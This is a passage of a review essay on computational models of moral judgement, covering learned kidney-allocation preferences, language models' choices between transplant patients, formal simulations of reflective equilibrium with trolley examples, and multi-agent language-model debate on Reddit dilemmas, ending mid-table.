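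Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and advise against using these particular weights. A real exchange would need to use finer categories than "30 or 70" and involve patients, donors and surgeons. The people making the judgements should also be able to get expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission, which the survey participants had to guess.

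### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose correcting a learned model for such gaps. (Walter Sinnott-Armstrong also worked on the kidney exchange study.) They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. They would train a model on the surgeon's own choices in hundreds of cases, then adjust it to predict what he would choose if he were informed, rational and impartial. If the prediction differed from his first thought, he would have a reason to reconsider, but the decision would remain his.

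Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would do the same with models of the general public and call the result "artificial improved democracy". As a precedent, they cite the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who argued in 1972 that the public would reject the death penalty if it knew more about it. The idea resembles coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's model is meant to approximate an ideal observer, but they treat the observer's disapproval only as evidence that an act is wrong.

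Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg justify correcting people's actual judgements for ignorance, confusion and bias by arguing that people already accept these as defects, since they criticise one another's judgements for them. The corrections would therefore hold people to their own standards. This argument works better for some corrections than for others.

To correct for ignorance, researchers would give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices change. On this view, the correction is legitimate if the information is relevant and the participants see it as relevant. Those conditions seem right, but someone still has to decide which facts to present. A leaflet on the causes of addiction might make people more lenient towards heavy drinkers, and one on relapse after transplants might make them less so, though both could be accurate and relevant.

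To correct for bias, researchers would leave out features such as race and religion. They would also check whether the model still treats black and white patients differently when everything else is equal, because a postcode can stand in for race. The justification is that the vast majority of participants in the team's surveys said that these features should not matter, but the correction still imposes an outside standard on the few who disagreed. Age is a harder case because it has the largest effect on the scores in the kidney exchange study, yet some people regard favouring the young as discrimination. If they are right, the correction should remove age even though participants named it more often than any other feature, and participants' agreement cannot show that favouring the young is unbiased.

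Confusion is the least straightforward. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest testing for it by describing patients with three, six or nine features. Someone who gives a feature much more weight when there are nine may have lost track, or may think the feature matters more in combination with the others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these are hard to tell apart. For example, having many children might count strongly for a patient in general but hardly at all for one convicted of child abuse. Researchers could show participants both of their answers and ask which they stand by, but then the participants would be deliberating for themselves and the model would no longer have to predict the result.

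Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have not tested all of these methods. They compare the finished system to GPS, which drivers sensibly trust over their own sense of direction. But drivers learn to trust GPS because it gets them where they meant to go, and a surgeon who followed the system would have no comparable way to check whether it was right.

### Whether people have stable weights to learn

All of this assumes that people's choices reveal a settled view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of those pairs appeared in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice.

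In the larger of two studies, the 52 participants analysed were at least 99% consistent on three pairs where almost everyone agreed. On three contested pairs, they gave their own less common answer 12% to 14% of the time. Someone choosing at random would do so at most half the time, so the inconsistency was substantial but far from random. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on every repeated pair.

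The inconsistency doesn't seem to come from carelessness, because people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They were less consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues note that this makes modeling harder, since close calls are also the most informative about how a person makes trade-offs. They add that someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick a different one each day without changing their mind.

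The researchers then trained a separate model on each session. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The small gap surprised the researchers, but it probably understates how consistent people are. Even when the researchers simulated participants who followed fixed rules perfectly, models from different sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time, because one session has too little data to determine a model precisely. This problem affected the models of different people less, because they were trained on all of each person's sessions.

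If people waver at random, the kidney exchange scores should still be fairly reliable, because they pool choices from 289 people and their order matters more than their exact values. Random wavering is a bigger problem for the surgeon's personal model. The model could still predict which patient he would choose more often, but if he would choose that patient only six times in ten, his choosing the other is weak evidence that he has made a mistake.

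### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Each participant considered three pairs of patients and explained their reasoning as they went. Two of the three pairs came from the repeated pairs in the stability study.

Many models of moral choice are linear, meaning that they add up a fixed number of points for each dependent, each year of life gained and so on. Some interviewees awarded points. Others settled hard cases on a single feature, and half of the 20 used thresholds or other rules that a linear model cannot represent. For example, one person cared whether a patient had any dependents but not whether there were one or two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". A linear model would have to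 count a second dependent as much as the first. Another interviewee gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other respects. The proposed test for confusion might well flag this change in weight, even though it is deliberate.

The kidney exchange study partly avoids this problem. Each of its eight patients has a separate score, so the three features can combine in any way. But this approach quickly becomes impractical as features are added. The five features in the larger stability study allow 5.76 million comparisons, so a modeller has to assume something about how features combine. Keswani and colleagues argue that no single assumption suits everyone and that each person needs their own kind of model.

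A model can predict people's choices well without reasoning as they do. In the stability study, one flexible type of model predicted each person's choices with about 90% accuracy. That may be enough for breaking ties, but it is less satisfactory for a patient who wants to know why someone else got the kidney, because the model's reasons may not be ones that any person holds. However, the evidence about how people reason comes from 20 people's accounts of three decisions, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons people report may differ from their actual ones.

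Four interviewees changed their minds while explaining themselves. One had said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said that more information might change their answers. A survey of quick choices misses these changes and doubts. Keswani and colleagues therefore suggest adding interviews to surveys and combining this approach with citizens' assemblies, a form of mini-public. The model would then learn from judgements people reached by deliberating, which seems a better starting point than correcting their first reactions afterwards.

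### Language models given the same choices

Language models have learned from a great deal of moral writing, which raises the question of whether surveys are still needed. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models choices that people had faced in earlier studies, including the two above. They presented the work at the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in June 2026. The models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025, so their preferences are a poor guide to those of current models.

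The models agreed with people when one patient was better on every count. They also agreed on the top two and bottom two of the eight patients in the kidney exchange study. For the four patients in between, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, and many models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, while two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People were more flexible. For example, they preferred a healthy 70-year-old to a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

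Some of these priorities depended on how the researchers asked. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could see their earlier answers and age first when they could not.

The models were also much more uniform than people. In a set of 14 choices, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. When the researchers put the same choices to each model 60 times, between 0.2% and 6.2% of its answers differed from its usual one. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models hide reasonable disagreement. But this compares one model answering repeatedly with a crowd of people answering once, so it does not show that the model is more dogmatic than an individual surgeon. A single person is fairly uniform too, as the stability study found. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one system repeatedly, so the relevant measure is the spread of that system's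 answers. This is a good reason not to let one model make every decision, because patients whom a large minority would favour could lose every time.

The models differed more clearly from people in how they handled indecision. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people. Rewording the option, for instance as "I need more information", made little difference overall.

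The models may have been right to choose rather than flip a coin. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news release, Fetzer (2026) quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may be indecisive because they don't want to accept agency. If so, some people flip a coin because they are reluctant to be responsible for a death, and a machine doesn't need to share that reluctance. But a coin flip is a fair way to choose between two patients with equally good claims, and a model that always picks the lighter drinker decides who lives based on a small difference.

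Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on further choices by the same people. The best, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy without the coin option and from 45% to 66% with it. A decision tree, a much simpler program trained only on these choices, did about as well, at 78% and 64%, so the language model's general knowledge apparently added little.

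After training, the models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of this error is unavoidable because the prompts described the patients but not the person choosing, and different people hesitate over different cases.

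## Computer simulations of reflective equilibrium

Some of the people interviewed about kidney patients changed their minds while explaining their choices, and a model trained on those choices would miss such changes. Reflective equilibrium allows people to revise both their principles and their judgements about cases, and several philosophers have written programs that simulate this process step by step. The programs have no moral knowledge and give no advice. The philosophers use them to study how the method behaves, for example whether it brings people who disagree closer together or only makes their initial views more coherent.

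### The model of Beisbart, Betz and Brun

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, begin with a finite pool of sentences about a topic. The pool includes the negation of every sentence in it, and a fixed list of valid arguments records which sentences follow from which. The program uses only these links, not the meanings of the sentences.

The simulated agent has commitments, which are the sentences she currently accepts. They cannot include both a sentence and its negation, but together they may imply a contradiction. She also has a theory, which is a set of sentences from the same pool that serve as her principles. The theory must be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from it. Both can leave some sentences undecided.

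Three measures, each running from 0 to 1, determine how good her position is. In the formulas, *N* is the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one.

- **Account** measures how closely the theory's content matches the commitments. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point, and a sentence that the theory implies but the agent has no view on costs 0.3. If the points add up to *D*, account is 1 − (*D*/*N*)².
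- **Systematicity** is higher when few principles imply many sentences. For a theory with *k* principles and *m* sentences in its content, it is 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*m*)², so every theory with a single principle gets the full score.
- **Faithfulness** measures how far the agent has kept her initial commitments. Each one she drops or reverses costs 1 point, new commitments cost nothing, and the formula is the same as for account.

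The achievement function combines them into a total score:

*Z* = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. Because misfits are squared, a small misfit carries very little penalty, and each further misfit adds a larger penalty than the last.

The agent first keeps her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest total score. Then she keeps that theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest score. She alternates between these steps, choosing at random among ties, until neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that she always reaches this point, because there are finitely many positions and every change raises the score.

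The stopping point may not be the global optimum, the position with the highest score. The most demanding target is a full equilibrium state, a global optimum in which the theory implies all the agent's commitments and nothing else.

### A trolley example

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

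- *Judge*: a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- *Switch*: a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
- *Bridge*: a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five workers.
- *Principle*: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

*Principle* implies *Judge* and *Bridge* and contradicts *Switch*. The agent initially accepts *Judge*, *Switch* and *Bridge*, and has no view on *Principle*. Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Faithfulness is 1 because she has not changed any commitments yet. Some of the theories she could adopt score as follows.

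| Theory | Misfit points | Account | Systematicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Principle* | 1.3 | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.942 |
| *Judge*, *Switch* and *Bridge* | 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.750 | 0.909 |
| *Switch* and *Bridge* | 1.3 | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| *Switch* | 2.3 | 0.669 | 1.000 | 0.818 |

*Principle* loses 1 point for contradicting *Switch* and 0.3 because she has no view on *Principle*. A theory that just lists her three verdicts fits them better but systematises them poorly, so *Principle* scores higher overall.

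Next she adjusts her commitments to fit the new theory. If she accepts *Principle* but keeps *Switch*, the total score is 0.966. If she drops her view on *Switch*, it is 0.991, and if she rejects *Switch*, it is 0.994. She therefore concludes that the bystander must not divert the trolley. No further change improves the score, and she has reached a full equilibrium state.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 2008 article on trolley cases is the source of these sentences, changed her mind about the switch in the same direction. She argued, roughly, that people may not force a stranger to make a sacrifice that they would refuse to make themselves. Nothing in the four-sentence version corresponds to that argument. The simulated agent gives up *Switch* because a tidy theory can accommodate the other two verdicts but not this one.

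She reaches a different result with weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. These make fit matter more than tidiness, so she adopts her three verdicts as the theory, rejects *Principle* and stops at a score of 0.950. Accepting *Principle* and rejecting *Switch* would score higher, at 0.994, but she would have to change her theory and her commitments together, and the rules let her change only one at a time.

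When the weights are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, faithfulness counts for more than account. She accepts *Principle* and keeps *Switch*. Her commitments were consistent at first but now contradict each other, yet no other position has a higher score.

Beisbart and colleagues' examples use seven sentences, including two rival principles that each imply several of the others. In one example, the agent starts with contradictory commitments and resolves this by dropping the one that fits worst with the rest. In another, she drops a judgement that contradicts nothing, only because her new principle doesn't imply it. That seems a bad reason to change one's mind in ethics. Someone who finds a good principle about killing may also think it wrong to break a promise to a dead friend, and she has no reason to give up that judgement just because the principle doesn't cover promises. Beisbart and colleagues note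 that the model could give firmer commitments more weight, but they left this out to limit the number of settings.

Some of these revisions also barely improve the agent's score. In a third example, her last change is to drop a commitment that her principle doesn't explain, which raises her score by only about 0.001. She would keep the commitment if the weight of faithfulness were raised from 0.10 to 0.12 and the weight of systematicity lowered by the same amount.

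### How often the process reaches its goal

Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points on their seven-sentence network. It reached a global optimum in 95% of runs, and three quarters of those optima were full equilibrium states. When they varied the weights at random across their examples, the figures were 88% and 65%. Full equilibrium was therefore the result in 71% of all runs with random starting points and 57% of all runs with random weights.

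Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model much more widely, on randomly generated networks of six to nine sentences and with 36 sets of weights. They also compared four variants, two that keep the squares in the formulas and two that use linear formulas, so that every misfit counts equally. In one variant of each pair, the agent considers every possible theory or set of commitments at each step, as in the original model. In the other, she can change her view of only one sentence at a time.

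| Formulas | Options at each step | Endings that are global optima | Endings in full equilibrium | Endings from contradictory starts that are consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (original) | All | 76% | 9% | 46% |
| Linear | All | 73% | 23% | 42% |
| Squared | One change | 33% | 5% | 45% |
| Linear | One change | 45% | 20% | 64% |

The chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* shows that the original model still usually finds a global optimum, but the share of full equilibrium states in *Full RE States* is far below that in the 2021 paper. The wider range of weights probably explains part of the drop, but it can't easily explain all of it, since random weights on the original network still gave 57%. That network, with its two neat principles, was probably unusually easy. Freivogel and Cacean reply that full equilibrium is a very high standard, and that someone who only wants to understand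 a subject better may not need to reach it.

The results on contradictions are mixed too. According to the chapter *Consistency*, when the original model started from consistent commitments, about 96% of its endings were also consistent. In the other 4%, it acquired a contradiction, as the trolley agent did. When the starting commitments were contradictory, more than half of the endings were too. These averages give some support to critics of reflective equilibrium, who often object "garbage in, garbage out".

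In the linear variants, the process always removes contradictions if account has more weight than faithfulness and never does if faithfulness has more weight, a sharp division that is not visible in the averages. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* describes this boundary. With the squared formulas, the transition is gradual. Whether reflective equilibrium removes contradictions therefore depends largely on whether a person cares more about fitting a theory or about keeping her initial views, which informal descriptions of the method rarely specify.

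An agent who changes one view at a time is more realistic than one who considers every possible set of commitments. Even with seven sentences, the second agent has 2,187 sets to compare. Freivogel mentions a detailed application of reflective equilibrium to the precautionary principle that involves more than a hundred elements, which would give a 48-digit number of sets. Nobody reasons by comparing that many, and no computer can do so either. But the one-change agents find global optima less often as the number of sentences grows, so results for small networks may not carry over to real moral problems.

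### Whether people end up agreeing

Since the 1970s, critics have objected that people who start with different moral views could each reach an equilibrium and still disagree. Some add that reaching equilibrium doesn't justify a view if every view could be justified that way.

Freivogel tested this with 13,000 random networks of seven sentences, each with two random sets of starting commitments. The analysis covers only runs that ended in full equilibrium, because Freivogel holds that a person who could still improve her position is not yet justified. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium.

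The same starting point can lead an agent to different end points, depending on how ties are resolved. Of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 23% led to more than one. Among pairs of agents who each had only one possible end point, 27% reached the same one. That is a fair amount of agreement for random starting points, but most pairs ended up with different views.

The agents did tend to become more compatible. Two agents are compatible if someone could accept everything both of them believe without contradiction. This was true of 7% of pairs at the start and 31% at the end. The starting figure is low partly because an agent whose own commitments contradict each other can't be compatible with anyone. Part of the improvement therefore comes from agents removing contradictions from their own views, which is a benefit but not quite what people usually mean by coming to agree.

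To test whether "anything goes", Freivogel ran the process from every possible starting point on 30 networks. In a typical network, 870 starting points led to full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different endings. So the method rules out many combinations of views. But it did not rule out any individual sentence, because in every network each sentence was part of some equilibrium, and so was its negation. In ethical terms, one person could reach equilibrium while believing that the bystander may divert the trolley, and another could reach it while denying this.

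Freivogel does not think this is a serious problem, because people who discover that others have reached opposite conclusions have a reason to reconsider. This reply is sensible, but it relies on something outside the model, whose agents never meet. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several incompatible views at once, but far from every view.

The amount of agreement depends on the weights. When Freivogel raised systematicity to 0.55, the share of compatible pairs rose from 18% at the start to 57% at the end. With systematicity at 0.10 and faithfulness at 0.44, it rose only from 13% to 23%, and the average similarity of the agents' views barely changed. (The starting figures differ because the weights affect which runs reach full equilibrium.) Freivogel's explanation is that few theories are both short and rich in consequences, so agents that value these qualities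 have fewer theories to choose from. This is plausible, and it suggests that critics have paid too little attention to the role of theory in the method. But it also means that the agents agree because they all prefer simple theories, and they would agree just as often if the simple theories in their network were false.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how citizens with incompatible religious and moral outlooks could all accept the same principles of justice. He hoped for an overlapping consensus. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, the website of the research project behind several of these studies, distinguishes this from a compromise. In an overlapping consensus, each citizen accepts the shared principles for moral reasons, and the principles are in reflective equilibrium with her own outlook. Rawls described such a consensus but did not try to show that it was likely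 to form.

Richard Lohse used the formal model to study when citizens with different outlooks could agree on shared principles. Rawls seems to have assumed that each citizen's outlook must positively support these principles. Lohse treated this as a hypothesis, since a citizen might also accept principles on which her religion is silent, or even principles that conflict with it in minor ways. Lohse's first simulations, from 2023, were consistent with Rawls's assumption, but they were highly idealised, and Lohse presented them as a benchmark for more realistic studies. Lohse's dissertation, *Pluralism, Consensus, and Justification* (2024), studies the same subject.

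Lohse helpfully treats reflective equilibrium as a test of whether a set of beliefs is justified. Beliefs pass if they *could* have resulted from the process, even though most citizens acquire their political principles by growing up with them, a history that no simulation of reflective equilibrium describes. On this reading, it also doesn't matter that no real person compares 2,187 sets of commitments.

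### Whether the method is too conservative

Brandt's complaint that the method may only reshuffle prejudices amounts to calling it too conservative. Freivogel tested that charge in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of principles that yields the starting commitments and adds whatever else follows from those principles. The other changes the commitments only if they are inconsistent, in which case it drops one at random.

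Freivogel compared the procedures across 11,250 set-ups, measuring how far each moved from the starting point, how often it left contradictions in place and how simple the resulting views were. The model did significantly better than the conservative procedures with some weights and worse with others. It did well when account and systematicity had most of the weight. Freivogel concludes that the method is not too conservative as long as it gives enough weight to theoretical virtues such as simplicity.

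This answers the complaint that the method can't change people's minds. It answers the worry about prejudice less well, because moving far from the starting point is not in itself an improvement, and a person with mostly sound judgements should not want to do so.

Some starting points also never change under any weights. Suppose a slaveholder's only commitments are the principle that only free people's interests count and everything that follows from it in his network. His theory fits his commitments perfectly, it has one principle, and he has not departed from his initial views. He scores 1 on all three measures, so his total is 1 whatever the weights, and he never changes his mind. The simulations start from random commitments, which are rarely this orderly, but a real ideology might be.

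Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium would reply that the slaveholder's principle also has to fit background theories, for instance about what enslaved people feel and are capable of. Beisbart and colleagues point out that a modeller can build such theories into the network of arguments, so that the slaveholder's principle conflicts with facts he has to accept. This would work, but the modeller would have to supply both the facts and the links that make them count against slavery. The formal procedure would then rely on the modeller's moral judgement about what is relevant.

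### Deliberating one case at a time

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model, in which agents meet new cases one by one, as philosophers do when someone invents another thought experiment. A case is a string of yes/no answers to questions about its features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, the largest share of features on which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle.

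Suppose the agents are deciding which killings are permissible, and the four questions are whether the act saves more people than it kills, whether the death is a side effect, whether the killer avoids touching the victim, and whether the victim consented. Diverting the trolley is then coded YYYN. A rule with YYYN at its centre and a tolerance of 0.25 permits that case and any case that differs from it in only one feature.

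Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. If there is no intuition, or if it agrees with the rule, she follows the rule. If they clash, she can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. When she returns to a postponed case, she ignores the intuition, so that she is certain to finish.

Now suppose the next case is NYYY and she feels it is permissible. It differs from YYYN in two features, so her rule forbids it. How she responds to this conflict affects her verdict on a later case, YYNY, about which she has no intuition.

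| Response to the clash | Rule afterwards | NYYY | YYNY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the central case to YYYY | YYYY, tolerance 0.25 | Accept | Accept |
| Change the central case to NYYN | NYYN, tolerance 0.25 | Accept | Reject |
| Raise the tolerance | YYYN, tolerance 0.5 | Accept | Accept |
| Suppress the intuition | YYYN, tolerance 0.25 | Reject | Reject |
| Postpone the case | YYYN, tolerance 0.25 | Not yet decided | Reject |

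The two changes to the central case are equally small and both fit her intuition, but they lead to opposite verdicts on YYNY. Verdicts in the model are final, and later changes to the rule must be consistent with all of them, so an early difference between two agents constrains everything they do afterwards.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents who considered cases with five features. Each agent worked independently and was certain to reach an equilibrium. When the agents started with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Agents who started with the same rule diverged less, but they still diverged, and they did so more when they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict between an intuition and a rule gave them another opportunity to choose differently.

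Agents who usually adjusted their tolerance agreed more than those who usually changed the central case, since there are only a few levels of tolerance to choose from. Some of them lowered it so far that they ended up accepting no cases. The groups came closest to full agreement when their members had the same starting rule, usual way of handling clashes, ranking of features by importance and number of intuitions, and met the cases in the same order. Even then agreement was not guaranteed, because an agent who usually changes the central case might do something else 2% of the time, and a few such departures were enough to separate her from the others.

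The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that people may fail to converge because they have different starting points. Baumgaertner and Lassiter show that people may fail to converge even from the same starting point, because the method leaves choices open along the way.

They also tried making the intuitions less random, by letting one feature determine whether the intuition favoured accepting or rejecting a case. To their surprise, this helped only when intuitions were rare. This may be because of how the model represents rules. A rule with any useful tolerance covers some cases that differ from its central case only in the decisive feature, so no rule can make that feature essential. An agent with many such intuitions is bound to face clashes she can't resolve properly. Unlike real people, she can't adopt the principle that killing is permissible only with consent.

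Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications favour success, so if idealised agents struggle to agree, real people who rely on the method alone should not expect to do better. This kind of inference can work. For example, a calculation that ignores air resistance overestimates a pendulum's swing, so the real swing will be shorter. But the simplifications here make it easier for each agent to reach an equilibrium, not necessarily for the group to agree. The rule that verdicts are final, for instance, ensures that every agent finishes, but it also stops her from undoing an early choice that separated her from everyone else. Baumgaertner and Lassiter concede in a footnote that their argument would fail if something about less ideal conditions promoted agreement, and the freedom to reconsider might do so.

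Their positive suggestion is more convincing. They think real communities that reach a shared equilibrium probably do so because their members influence one another. Judges follow precedents, for instance, and teachers tell students which verdict on a thought experiment most philosophers accept. Such influence would produce agreement, though telling students that a verdict is popular does not give them a reason to think it correct.

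These results may not be directly comparable with Freivogel's, in which 27% of pairs agreed completely. Baumgaertner and Lassiter advise against direct comparisons because the two models represent different versions of the method. Agents in the model of Beisbart and colleagues can reconsider everything at every step and prefer simple theories. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents do neither. Rawls's and Goodman's descriptions of reflective equilibrium are loose enough to cover both versions.

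### From the models to the method

Since the sentences and cases have no moral content, the results would be the same if they concerned etiquette or astrology. For some purposes this doesn't matter. Critics had suspected that reflective equilibrium was a metaphor that nobody could spell out consistently, and a working model is enough to refute that. A single well-understood run can also provide a counterexample to a general claim, such as that coherence always preserves a person's starting views, or that careful reasoners who begin with the same principle must end with the same one.

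Showing that the method justifies moral beliefs is much harder. DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a project page from Gregor Betz's research group, describes the 2021 simulations as "an instrumental justification of the method", because the step-by-step process is likely to lead to a full equilibrium state. The later tests make this doubtful for most networks and weights. Even a perfectly reliable process would be justified only as a means to that state. Critics of reflective equilibrium dispute whether people in that state have justified moral beliefs, and using account, systematicity and faithfulness as the model's measures of success presupposes an answer.

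The modellers acknowledge that many results depend on the weights. Beisbart and colleagues regard this as a discovery about the method, since anyone who uses it has to trade simplicity against fit and fit against conviction, and most descriptions of the method don't mention this. They offer three views of where the weights might come from: particular weights might be part of the definition of reflective equilibrium, the weights might vary with the topic, or each person might be free to choose her own. The last option fits the widest range of real reasoning, but they admit that it could make the method seem arbitrary.

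They also check how robust their results are. For a given network and starting point, they prove that if several sets of weights lead to the same global optima, so does every mixture of those weights. A modeller who finds that a few sets agree therefore doesn't need to test the mixtures. Freivogel repeated the convergence study with four other sets of weights and found the same general pattern, although its strength varied a good deal. Freivogel and Cacean conclude from their larger study that nothing general can be said about how well the model performs, and that a modeller has to choose a variant and weights to suit the context.

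These answers are reasonable if the aim is to understand the method, but they work less well as a defence of it. Beisbart and colleagues suggest choosing weights that make the results as plausible as possible, and say there would be a strong case for reflective equilibrium if some set of weights gave it many desirable features while avoiding the objections. But a modeller who selects weights because they produce good behaviour can't treat that behaviour as independent evidence for the method. She would need a separate reason to think that people ought to weigh simplicity and conviction in those proportions.

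Anyone who used the program to decide a real case would face the same difficulty. In the trolley example, the agent rejects *Switch* with one set of weights and keeps it with another. A person who ran the program to find out whether the bystander may divert the trolley would first have to decide how much a neat principle should count against a firm conviction, which is a large part of what she was unsure about.

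## Language models debating everyday moral dilemmas

Language models can read a dilemma in the words of the person who faced it and respond to one another's arguments, which the agents in simulations of reflective equilibrium cannot do. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and may revise their own. Researchers have mostly used this procedure to improve accuracy on questions with known answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, applied it to questions that have no known answer. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts. They ran more than 30,000 debates, including some with open models.

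The conflicts come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Some of Delphi's situations came from the same forum. The five possible verdicts are that the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 3,272 posts from early 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not been trained on them, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most.

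The researchers compared two debate formats. In a simultaneous debate, each model gives a verdict and a short explanation without seeing the other's. If the verdicts differ, each model reads the other's response and both answer again. In a sequential debate, the models answer in a fixed order, so the second reads the first one's verdict before giving its own. Both formats end when the verdicts match or after four rounds. The researchers told the models that getting the verdict right mattered most and that they should not switch merely to reach consensus.

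### A dispute about Disneyland

In one sequential debate, the poster is a 28-year-old man in the UK whose girlfriend wants them to visit Disneyland in Florida. She calls it a dealbreaker. He doesn't want to go, thinks it unacceptable for adults to be seen there without children, and would have to spend savings meant for moving house.

Gemini answered first and blamed the girlfriend for pressing her boyfriend into an expensive trip. Claude blamed neither of them, because both had honestly stated incompatible wishes, and GPT-4.1 agreed with Claude. No model changed its verdict in the second round. In the third, Gemini switched to blaming both, arguing that the boyfriend could have suggested a compromise such as a later trip. Claude replied that compromise on fundamental values isn't always possible or healthy. In the fourth round Gemini blamed neither, which made the verdict unanimous.

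Some of this resembles moral deliberation, since Gemini raised a new consideration and Claude answered it. But Claude's opening argument prevailed, and Gemini described itself as "reverting" to a verdict it had never given. Claude also wrote that the man was not belittling his girlfriend's interests, which overlooks his remark about adults at Disneyland. None of the models discussed that remark, though a human reader might think it the worst thing in the post.

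### Which models changed their verdicts

In the simultaneous debates, the models often agreed before reading each other's responses. When they disagreed, some were far more willing than others to change their positions.

| Pair | Agreed in first round | Never agreed | Dilemmas in which each model revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
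| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 revised its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini. It was also the most lenient towards posters, blaming the other party in 79% to 85% of first-round verdicts, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. Because GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict, the final verdicts in its debates largely matched its own first-round verdicts.

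GPT-4.1 was no longer stubborn in sequential debates. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When the order was reversed, they did so only 40% of the time, less often than when neither could see the other's answer. So reading GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree with it. When all three models took part, nearly every debate ended in consensus, but the order still affected the verdict. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, the models ended up blaming the other party in more than 70% of dilemmas. The effect disappeared when Claude went second.

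Gemini's verdicts changed even before it had received any arguments. It blamed the other party in about 27% of the dilemmas when it judged them alone, and in about 51% in the first round of a simultaneous debate. The prospect of a debate may not fully explain the difference, because the prompts also differed in wording and format. Still, Gemini's first-round verdicts matched its solo verdicts only slightly more than half the time, so it is hard to identify its own view of a dilemma.

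### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe these patterns with a statistical model that has two main ingredients. Inertia is a language model's tendency to repeat its last verdict, and conformity is its tendency to adopt verdicts that others have given. Each possible verdict *v* gets a score:

score(*v*) = θ + φ + α·*s* + γ₁·*n*₁ + γ₂·*n*₂

Here θ is the language model's general preference for that verdict, and φ reflects how strongly the dilemma favours it. *s* is 1 if the language model chose *v* in the previous round and 0 otherwise. *n*₁ is the number of times others chose *v* in earlier rounds, and *n*₂ is the number who have chosen it so far in the current round. The probability of a verdict is proportional to *e* raised to its score, so each term in the score multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

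| Model | Own last verdict | Each use by others in earlier rounds | Each use by others earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
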